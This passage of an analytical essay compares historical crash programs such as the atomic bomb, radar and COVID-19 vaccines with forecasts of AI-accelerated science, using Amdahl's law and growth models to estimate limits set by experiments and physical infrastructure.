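Before 2020, the mumps vaccine was the usual example of fast development. Maurice Hilleman, a scientist at Merck, took a sample of the virus from his sick daughter in March 1963, and American regulators licensed the vaccine in December 1967. That took 57 months, compared with 11 for the first COVID-19 vaccine. Most vaccines took ten years or more. These comparisons suggest that COVID-19 vaccine developers saved roughly four to nine years, working 5 to 11 times as fast.

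The higher figure overstates the time saved. A typical ten-year count includes early research on how to make the vaccine, which COVID-19 developers had mostly done before the virus appeared. It also includes months when a company is deciding whether to pay for the next trial. The mumps vaccine is a better comparison, though Hilleman used an old method, weakening the virus by growing it in chicken cells.

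If we count from the 2005 discovery that made mRNA usable, the vaccine took just over 15 years, so saving four to nine years is a speed-up of only about 1.25 to 1.6 times. The time from 2020 measures how fast developers can make a vaccine when the science is ready. The longer period comes closer to measuring how fast the science itself moved, although researchers weren't working on a COVID-19 vaccine for most of it.

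These estimates compare the vaccines with work that nobody was hurrying. Operation Warp Speed alone saved much less time before the first authorization. Pfizer had refused development money from the program, and Britain authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December 2020, less than three weeks after the first American authorization. Without the American program, the first vaccine might have come at the same time or a few months later, though there would have been fewer doses.

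The table brings the estimates together.

| | Atomic bomb | Microwave radar | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 43 months | 24 to 39 months | 11 months |
| Time saved | 2 to 10 years | 4 months to 3.5 years | 4 to 9 years |
| Speed-up | 1.6 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 | 5 to 11 |
| Earlier starting date | Discovery of fission, 1938 | British magnetron, 1940 | Modified mRNA, 2005 |
| Speed-up from that date | 1.3 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 1.25 to 1.6 |

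The vaccines have by far the highest speed-up in the short count but one of the lowest in the long count. Much of the apparent difference between the programs therefore comes from how much of the science was finished before the count began.

### Wartime research and later patents

Statistical studies can compare hundreds of cases instead of a few famous ones. Gross and Sampat sorted American patents from 1930 to 1970 into clusters, one for each area of technology in each county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded research, then compared how patenting changed in clusters with larger and smaller shares.

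These clusters had grown at similar rates before 1940 but diverged after the war. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. The most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 percent more patents a year by 1970 than clusters with no OSRD patents. Continued government funding doesn't seem to explain this, because private patenting grew too and new firms moved in.

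OSRD might have chosen fields that were already about to grow quickly. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose them for their immediate military use, not their commercial promise, and that the clusters had followed similar trends before the war. This answers only part of the objection, because OSRD spent more on radar than on anything else, and the magnetron, which arrived in 1940, would have led to many electronics patents even without OSRD.

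Inventors may also have moved from clusters with little funding to clusters with more, which would widen the gap between the clusters without making the country more inventive. American patenting did pull ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, so the effect was probably more than inventors moving within the United States. But Europe was also recovering from the war, which may explain part of the American lead.

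The study measures how many patents people filed, not how soon discoveries came. Patents vary widely in importance, so a 30 percent increase could consist entirely of small improvements. Patents also give an incomplete picture of wartime research. In their summary of related work, Gross and Sampat report that at the height of the war the government kept more than half of patent applications secret in some fields and up to 90 percent in others. This secrecy made it harder for other inventors to build on the work, so a crash program can slow later research as well as speed up its own.

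### Aircraft plants under pressure

Factories also learned to produce faster during the war. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, which some economists thought impossible. In 1944 alone the industry built about twice that number. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) studies how large orders affected productivity, using monthly records from 61 plants that built 83 models.

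Earlier studies had found that plants with more experience needed fewer hours to build an aircraft. But the government also gave more orders to plants that were already efficient, so experience might have been a result of high productivity rather than its cause. Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in orders that came from shifts in military strategy. When the Army needed more bombers, most bomber plants received more orders, whether or not they had become more efficient. He predicted each plant's orders from the output of all other production lines making the same broad type of aircraft.

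He found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same relation held for large increases, doubling a plant's orders would raise its output per hour by about 26 percent. After the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60 percent more in plants that were already using their equipment heavily than in other plants. Managers under pressure replaced hand-building with production lines, sent work to outside suppliers and tried to reduce absenteeism.

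This result may not apply to industry as a whole. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that output per unit of labor and capital in American manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. Both findings could be true, since one plant may learn from a surge in orders while other factories lose time converting to unfamiliar products.

Ilzetzki's study is useful evidence about scale-up, which took most of the time in the penicillin and radar programs. It doesn't measure how fast people discover things, because the engineers already knew how to build aircraft and were learning to build them with less work.

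### Programs that had money and missed their goals

All the estimates so far come from successes, so they exaggerate what a sponsor should expect from a new crash program. Three well-funded efforts missed their goals, although none had quite the money or urgency of the Manhattan Project.

President Nixon asked for a campaign against cancer in 1971, comparing it to the efforts that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years, but the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. Cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 scientists did not know which genes caused them. They identified the first of these genes in human tumors only in the early 1980s. The campaign missed its goal, but it paid for some of the biology that led to better drugs decades later,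 and it may have made those drugs arrive sooner.

In April 1984 Health Secretary Margaret Heckler said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no HIV vaccine has been approved, though funders spent more than $800 million a year in many of those years. The best result in a large trial was about 31 percent efficacy, in Thailand in 2009. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of immune cells, and almost nobody's immune system clears it without treatment. By contrast, most people recover from COVID-19, so researchers knew from the start that the immune system could clear that virus.

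The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers powered a jet engine with a reactor on the ground and flew another reactor in a bomber without using it to power the plane. But they couldn't build a reactor that was powerful enough to fly the aircraft and light enough to carry along with the shielding the crew needed. Long-range missiles and midair refueling also made the aircraft less useful, and President Kennedy canceled the program. The basic physics was well understood, so a program can fail even when it doesn't need a new scientific discovery.

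Most successful programs began with something that already worked on a small scale.

| Program | What already worked when large-scale funding began | Met its goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin from mold | The drug cured infected mice | Yes |
| Microwave radar | The magnetron had tracked aircraft | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | Fission, but not a chain reaction | Yes |
| Hydrogen bomb | No workable concept | Yes |
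| Synthetic penicillin | No way to close the ring | No |
| War on cancer | Treatments for a few cancers | No |
| HIV vaccine | No example of reliable immunity | No |
| Nuclear aircraft | Reactors too heavy for a useful plane | No |

A small working example doesn't guarantee success, but with one, the sponsor knows that the main task is to improve or enlarge it. Without one, people may spend years on a method that can't work. A program can still recover if someone finds the missing idea, as happened with the hydrogen bomb.

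Partial progress was also less useful in some of the failed programs than in the search for better penicillin molds. A nuclear aircraft with half the necessary power, for example, could not fly. This difference is easier to see in hindsight, since the cancer campaign also made useful partial progress by curing some patients.

These failures reduce the average time saved. If half of all crash programs failed and saved no time, and the rest saved five years each, the average saving would be two and a half years. The true failure rate is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of the programs that sponsors started.

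## Does AI remove the constraints that remained in these programs?

AI could remove much of the delay that came from missing ideas and some of the delay that came from design mistakes. Reasoning alone can't make cells grow faster or build a factory, but good planning can reduce how often a program has to wait for either.

### Five limits with plenty of reasoning

AI would do least to shorten the time that biological processes take. Moderna's volunteers needed about six weeks to receive two doses and develop a measurable response, and better reasoning would not have shortened that for the same vaccine. Blekhman lists similar waits elsewhere in biomedicine in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Researchers may spend many months breeding mice with the right genes, and for some diseases they must let the animals grow old before they learn anything. AI could help them choose the right experiment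 the first time, so they would have to start over less often.

Part of building a factory is solving engineering problems. Before Pfizer could open its first deep-tank penicillin plant, engineers had to work out how to stop the foam and sterilize the air. AI might have found those solutions sooner, but workers would still have had to make and install the tanks. Robots may eventually do that work, but manufacturers would first have to build enough of them.

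AI can help most when an idea is missing. The hydrogen bomb program lacked a necessary concept for 13 months after Truman's order, though finding it required no new measurement.

AI could help choose reliability tests but could seldom replace them. It might have suggested the vacuum test that would have exposed Apollo 6's weak fuel lines, but someone would still have had to run it. People may also demand more testing of a drug or machine that AI designed if they understand it less well than one they designed themselves.

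Organizational delays depend on who has the authority to decide. OSRD saved weeks or months by letting contractors start under letters of intent. Blekhman writes that a research grant now takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. AI could draft and review the application in an afternoon, but the applicant would still have to wait for the agency to act.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. A laboratory could have taken these steps without AI, though it would have had less reason to if each drug took months to design.

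### Why the old programs might understate AI

The old programs could hire only existing scientists, and OSRD had drawn in most of the country's top physicists by late 1941. A company can start another copy of an AI model as soon as it has a free computer. The copy is already trained, so Brooks's law should matter less.

But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, like Scherer's parallel teams that follow their leaders' ideas. Using several models would help, unless their makers trained them in much the same way.

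AI could also think much faster than people, but even those who expect the most from it accept that speed alone would not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online supplement, they illustrate Amdahl's law with a shopping trip that takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the store. A car would shorten the ride but not the time in the store.

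They also argue that better thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments. A good enough reasoner may notice that the answer is already in old data, or find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It can run many rough tests at once, combine several experiments and separate the results afterward, or build faster equipment. It can also design something that works whichever theory is right, much as DuPont's extra fuel channels let the Hanford reactor run despite a gas nobody had predicted.

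An invented example shows how much a clever design can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, each test takes a week, and researchers can mix compounds without spoiling the result.

| Method | Tests | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | about 500 on average | about 500 on average |
| All 1,000 separately, at once | 1,000 | 1 |
| Mix half the remaining compounds, test, repeat | 10 | 10 |
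| Ten overlapping mixtures, at once | 10 | 1 |

For the last method, researchers give each compound a ten-digit binary number. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The results, read in order with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, give the number of the compound that works.

The clever design needs only ten tests, but a rich sponsor could also finish in a week by paying to run all 1,000 at once. Crash programs already saved time this way. Better experimental design would have helped them mainly when tests were too expensive to run by the hundred at once, such as full-scale firings of the F-1 engine, or when each test depended on the result of the last. Even with the clever design, the search still takes a week, because someone has to run the tests.

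Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can notice a bottleneck and remove it, citing the Human Genome Project, which improved methods and equipment helped finish two years early. The example only partly supports their argument, because the most important new machine took years of physical development. AI might have shortened that work, but we can't tell by how much from the genome project.

Their example of learning from old data is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919, but it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so Yudkowsky and Soares think careful people did not need to wait for the eclipse. This is easier to say about a theory that turned out to be right. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained the same oddity with an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan and spent years looking for in vain.

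Old data can fit more than one explanation, and sometimes they don't contain the answer, as Los Alamos learned when it tested plutonium from a reactor. The argument is therefore strongest in fields that already have good data and well-understood laws, and weaker in much of biology.

### Why they might overstate AI

Governments chose most crash programs because the principles were already known. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project needed very little new nuclear physics and had an unusually clear goal. Levin and Maas use the word "runway" for this stage, when a field's theoretical breakthroughs are done and a large engineering effort could finish the job in a few years. They expect such a field to have well-defined sub-problems, several ways around likely obstacles and quick feedback from tests.

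Both pairs asked whether a government could build general AI in a crash program. How fast AI could then do other science is a different question, but it depends on similar conditions. If AI worked on every disease at once, research on many of them would be far from ready for a crash program, so the average gain would be smaller than the history of penicillin or radar suggests.

One reply to this objection is that AI could also do the earlier research. The hydrogen bomb program began without a workable concept, and its scientists found one. But a thousand chemists did not find a practical way to synthesize penicillin, so success is far from certain. The objection is strong against the claim that AI would speed up all of science equally, but it has little force when the claim is about one well-understood project.

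Crash programs also took people and materials from other work. Martin and Halina note that many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and that the war then let the government put most of the relevant experts to work on the bomb. A program can move quickly when it has priority over all others, but not every program can have that priority. If AI proposed ten times as many drugs in every field, they would compete for the same laboratories, volunteers and factories.

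AI relieves part of this problem, since a new copy of a model can be put to work without taking it off another project. Laboratories can also expand over a few years. But if AI makes ideas easier to produce, the first effect would probably be longer waits to test them.

The old programs also had exceptional authority. General MacArthur could in effect order his soldiers to take atabrine, and the Treasury lent the Manhattan Project silver for its magnets. A company can't do either, however good its AI model is, but a government still could. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and the government used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is unlikely to do the same for ordinary research.

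### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics is the cleanest test of how well AI can supply missing ideas, because proving a theorem doesn't require breeding mice or building a plant. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. In February 2026, Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, had solved it in a few hours and about thirty attempts.

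In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

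The Erdős result is good evidence that AI can supply an idea that specialists have missed for decades. The hydrogen bomb program might have gained a lot from that ability in 1950. But neither result is enough to estimate how much AI speeds up research in general, because a list of solved problems leaves out the ones the models failed to solve.

Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting for anything to grow or fail. The time they have for checking could become the next limit, and Jeannot warns that machine-written results could overwhelm the people who have to evaluate them. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, which should help in mathematics more than in most sciences.

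### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, and that it might lead to a new gene-editing tool. The company's biologists had asked the model to search a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of them.

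Anthropic said that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked almost 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. By the company's figures, the agents therefore got much less done per hour than an expert would. They finished sooner because so many worked at once, which is also how crash programs saved time.

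Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years and shared key results with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might have trained later models on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

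If Claude received hints from the Copenhagen research, we could learn little from the 21 hours about how fast it can discover something unaided. Even if it received none, we shouldn't compare 21 hours with four years, because the Copenhagen group was studying the enzymes more broadly, and Mestre says the group had found what Anthropic calls Claude's key contribution more than a year earlier. Previous research had also identified the enzyme.

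The laboratory work has hardly begun. Anthropic's scientists have not established what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. The agents may have saved weeks or months at the start of a project that could take years.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's main effort to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. One of its principal architects has compared its ambition to Apollo's and its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists promises of research awards, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies, and describes their plans for autonomous laboratories in which robots would run experiments.

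Genesis lacks the money of a crash program. At an event covered in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, its director, Darío Gil, reported more than 5,000 proposals and 297 projects, so fewer than 6 percent of the proposals led to a project. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, they would spend only a sixteenth of the $80 billion that Levin and Maas calculate for a program on the Manhattan Project's scale.

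"We are limited by funding," Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Both houses of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee recommended at most about $468 million for related work. Gil also said that preparing old datasets for AI still took a huge amount of effort and that many scientific instruments needed upgrading. For now, the program is limited partly by money and routine preparation, which the wartime programs had less trouble securing.

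The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year. That is ambitious for a whole country but modest next to claims that AI could make science ten times faster. Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge the program by one great achievement. But Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Gil has named some targets, including quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercial fusion plants in the 2030s.

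It is too early to measure any speed-up, but the Genesis Mission awards show where researchers expect one. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes a project at Fermilab, a physics laboratory, that aims to cut the time to design specialized chips from months to minutes. Manufacturers would still need time to make the chips. A fusion company will build a detailed simulation of its demonstration device. The simulation could replace some tests, but the company's engineers will have to run the real device to find out how far they can trust the simulation.

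There are signs that Genesis is diverting funds from other research, as earlier crash programs did. The American Institute of Physics reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would end the Energy Department's funding for atmospheric system research, cut its Earth and environmental modeling by 76 percent, and focus the remaining work partly on AI and Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to the program. The administration may have wanted some of these cuts anyway, so we can't attribute them all to Genesis.

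### Building the data centers

AI labor also depends on factories and construction, because every copy of a model needs chips and electricity. Funding is plentiful. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that NASA's peak share of the economy would equal about $244 billion a year today, and that US spending on AI hardware was already on course to average about $230 billion a year over the next three years. In 2019, Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project had a budget close to the Manhattan Project's, but that gap has largely closed.

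Builders have used the money to save time. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive. Power supply is harder to speed up, because plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, and a finished data center can't run without electricity.

Berg and Ho asked how fast AI could grow if the government pooled the country's AI chips for one training run. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could get that power by claiming gas plants already planned for 2027 or by taking it from existing stations. Electricity would then be a smaller obstacle than chips, at least for a while. As in the war, the program would save time partly by taking priority over other customers, who would have to give up some of their power.

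According to an estimate published in July 2025, a government crash program could reach a given amount of computing by the end of 2027, about two years early. Counting from the publication date, that is a 1.8-fold speed-up, near the bottom of the range for the atomic bomb. The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and the government has not started such a program.

Chip supply could also hold the work back. Memory chips became scarce in late 2025 as AI companies bought more of them, and a new memory factory takes years to build. AI can help engineers design better chips or get more work out of existing ones, which may be quicker than waiting for a new factory.

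Even with enough chips and power, developers have to run smaller experiments before they risk a very large training run. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. More computers would let developers run more of these experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for the results before starting the large run.

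## How much faster could science become if experiments still take time?

If a tenth of a research project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, the project can't become more than ten times faster. Science as a whole could speed up by more than that, because laboratories could run many more projects at once and avoid some of the waits. Forecasts differ mainly over how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

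### The case for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper each year and the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

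Progress would grow more slowly than effort, for two reasons. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones take more work, an effect economists call "fishing out". Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times as much effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast.

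They put both effects into a standard model of growth, in which S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

If effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, reaching that rate immediately requires effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, because researchers are using up the easy ideas ten times as fast. After ten years, effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year, reaching about 1,000 times its original level after ten years.

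This calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They support this with a rough check. Labor accounts for about 70 percent of research spending, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, and assume that physical inputs don't grow at all. Under these assumptions, effort must jump by a factor of about 80 and grow by 57 percent a year, reaching about 7,400 times its starting level after ten years.

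Even their conservative scenario supplies much more than that. In it, AI companies can't make their training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model is the assumption that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In the model, more thought keeps speeding up progress without limit, even if nobody builds another laboratory, whereas under Amdahl's law the experiments would set a limit. They concede in a footnote that researchers might run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. The rate of progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort, and ten million times the effort would make progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never got harder to find. Because effort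 would reach that level only at the end of the decade, the average speed-up over the ten years, which they don't calculate, would be about 7 times. The decade would then bring about 70 years of progress instead of 100.

### Does the slowest field hold back the rest?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why the need for experiments probably won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could raise it even if medicine made no progress. People could also devote the equivalent of millions of years of research labor to designing the best experiments, and would have strong reasons to build more equipment. Finally, AI systems might be better suited to research than human brains, since they could master many fields and study one problem for thousands of lifetimes.

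The argument about averages depends on how people use the results. Suppose they spend half their money on goods that research makes ten times cheaper and half on goods whose price stays the same. The average improvement is 5.5 times. But if people need both kinds of goods in fixed proportions, their usual purchases cost 55 percent as much as before, so they can afford only 1.8 times as much. Even if the cheaper goods became free, they could afford only twice as much.

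The economists Jones and Tonetti found that slow tasks have held back growth in much this way. They calculated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical rate, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Most growth came from automating more tasks, because better machines did little to raise output while people still had to do the remaining tasks at the old speed.

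This is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse because they also measure a century of progress by productivity. They admit that a field can become a smaller part of the economy as its products get cheaper, which makes a simple average misleading. A decade of AI research could well produce a century's worth of theorems and software, but AI would probably also have to speed up the slow fields to produce a century's worth of productivity growth. Their argument therefore depends more on better experiments and more equipment. Jones and Tonetti's result also suggests that the gains could be very large if AI did automate the remaining tasks.

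### What a Vienna study found in biomedicine

In 2025, researchers at the Medical University of Vienna estimated how much AI could speed up biomedical research, one of those slow fields. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* collects 20 speed-ups from 16 publications. It divides research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and counts only running experiments as physical work.

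Most of the speed-ups were either below 3x or very large (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive tasks). The researchers therefore chose a speed-up of 2x for both kinds of task with current AI, and 100x for cognitive tasks and 25x for physical tasks with a much more advanced future AI.

The large speedups come from narrow tasks under good conditions. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors say they need 10 to 40 hours. An automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person could. But it handled 16 samples at once, which doesn't make any single reaction finish sooner.

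The Vienna researchers then applied their figures to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the 12 months are biological waiting that nobody can shorten. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Physical work at normal speed | 2 times as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at normal speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
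| 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Speeding up the thinking a hundredfold makes the whole project only three times as fast if laboratory work continues at its old pace. If advanced AI does both the thinking and the laboratory work, the project is ten times as fast.

Eight senior biomedical researchers compared these figures with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought a 100-fold speedup was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about forming hypotheses, and seven thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

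Some of the limits they described were simple waits. For example, one project had to wait three months to measure the effect of a treatment. Others came from institutions. The Vienna study cites a finding that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Journals could shorten that wait without any new science.

Eight people are a small sample, and they were judging AI systems that didn't exist yet. Their doubts about hypotheses and experimental design may prove wrong if AI gets good enough at thinking, but the three-month wait would remain.

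### Putting the figures into Amdahl's law

The calculations here are new arithmetic and not results from the Vienna study. Suppose half of a project's time goes to cognitive work and half to physical work, and AI speeds them up 100 and 25 times:

speed-up = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/25) = 40

Now suppose that nobody can shorten 10 percent of the time, and that the rest is divided equally:

speed-up = 1 / (0.45/100 + 0.45/25 + 0.10) = 8.2

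The next table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of time nobody can shorten | Speed-up at 100 and 25 times | Speed-up if everything else were instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | no limit |
| 1 percent | 29 | 100 |
| 5 percent | 14 | 20 |
| 10 percent | 8 | 10 |
| 25 percent | 3.7 | 4 |

If just 1 percent of a project's time is fixed, the project loses more than a quarter of the gain. At these speeds, AI could make a project ten times as fast only if no more than about 8 percent of its time were fixed.

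Steps that can't be sped up usually take a larger share of the time in a crash program than in an ordinary one, because the sponsor has already shortened everything else. Pfizer's vaccine took 335 days from the viral sequence to authorization, and 137 of those days came after the large trial began. If AI had done all the earlier work instantly, the vaccine would have arrived just under 2.5 times as fast.

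An ordinary project has more time that could be cut than a crash program does. The mumps vaccine took 57 months, and cutting that to 137 days would make it almost 13 times faster. AI could therefore make ordinary research ten times faster without coming close to a tenfold gain over a well-run crash program.

### Why the ceilings can move

Instant recruitment and review would have cut the 137 days to 82, the time needed for the two doses and the safety follow-up. This would have raised the largest possible speed-up from 2.5 to about 4. Most of that increase would have come from more staff and better planning.

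People also have more reason to shorten a delay once it takes up most of a project. In the Vienna example, biological waiting takes up 8 percent of the original project and 83 percent of the fastest version. A test that took half as long would shorten the original by only 4 percent but the fastest version by about 40 percent.

Sometimes researchers can replace a slow step. A doctoral student might once have spent years working out the structure of one protein. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict a structure in seconds, and researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million. The Vienna study left out such changes, so its figures could be too low for fields where simulations can replace experiments.

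AlphaFold also shows that AI may need a lot of data before it can replace experiments. Duraisamy guesses that the data used to train AlphaFold took about 100,000 years of doctoral work. Fields without such data would have to collect it first. Even with that data, AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's shape, so researchers still need experiments to find out much of what the protein does.

Whole economies have grown past limits by replacing a scarce input. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes how population, wages and the stock of equipment all grew quickly during the Industrial Revolution. In the old economy, such growth would have made land much scarcer and rents much higher. Rents hardly rose, probably because coal replaced wood and other fuels that had to be grown on land.

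Finally, society can build more laboratories. Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. If 1,000 laboratories each complete a project every three years, 10,000 laboratories would complete ten times as many, though each project would still take three years. The gain is smaller when each project depends on the one before.

### How fast could laboratories and factories multiply?

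*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that once robots can do factory work, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis revised in May 2026, estimates in more detail how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and the technology otherwise stayed the same. It uses American government tables of how much each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with figures on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out.

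The table gives the doubling time for factories that run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor, with all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Poorer mines and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Time for construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
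| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

The largest change comes from consumption, which is a choice rather than a physical limit. Construction time matters less because the estimate assumes that robots could put up most buildings in about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

These doubling times apply only after the economy has shifted toward making machinery. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output today and would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing version. In a simple model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first doubling takes about five years if people devote 13 percent of today's output to the new robot industry, and about twelve years if they devote 0.1 percent.

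If the first doubling took five years and later ones took 1.2 to 2.2 years each, industry would be 10 to 36 times its original size after a decade. If laboratories grew at the same rate and the number of projects grew with them, MacAskill and Moorhouse's rule for duplicated work implies that science would progress about 6 to 15 times as fast by the end of the decade, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So a tenfold speed-up is possible even if no experiment gets any shorter, but it would probably take most of a decade to reach. The decade would start only when robots could do nearly all physical work, which may be well after AI can do research. Some things that research needs, such as volunteers for medical trials, wouldn't grow with industry.

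### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine reasons why AI might not raise economic growth above 30 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years. They rated each reason "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent such growth, but put the overall chance of it happening this century at about even, assuming AI can do nearly all human work.

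Those judgments are compatible because many small risks can add up to a large one. As an invented example, if nine objections were independent, and five had a 10 percent chance each of being right and four had a 5 percent chance each, there would be only a 48 percent chance that all nine were wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are related, which makes it more likely that all nine are wrong.

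One objection is that growth would run into shortages of land, energy or equipment. The reply is that people have built on less than 2 percent of habitable land and that sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy the world uses. Equipment is a harder problem because it takes time to build. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by 15 percent in its best years, so explosive growth would have to be about twice as fast as China's best years.

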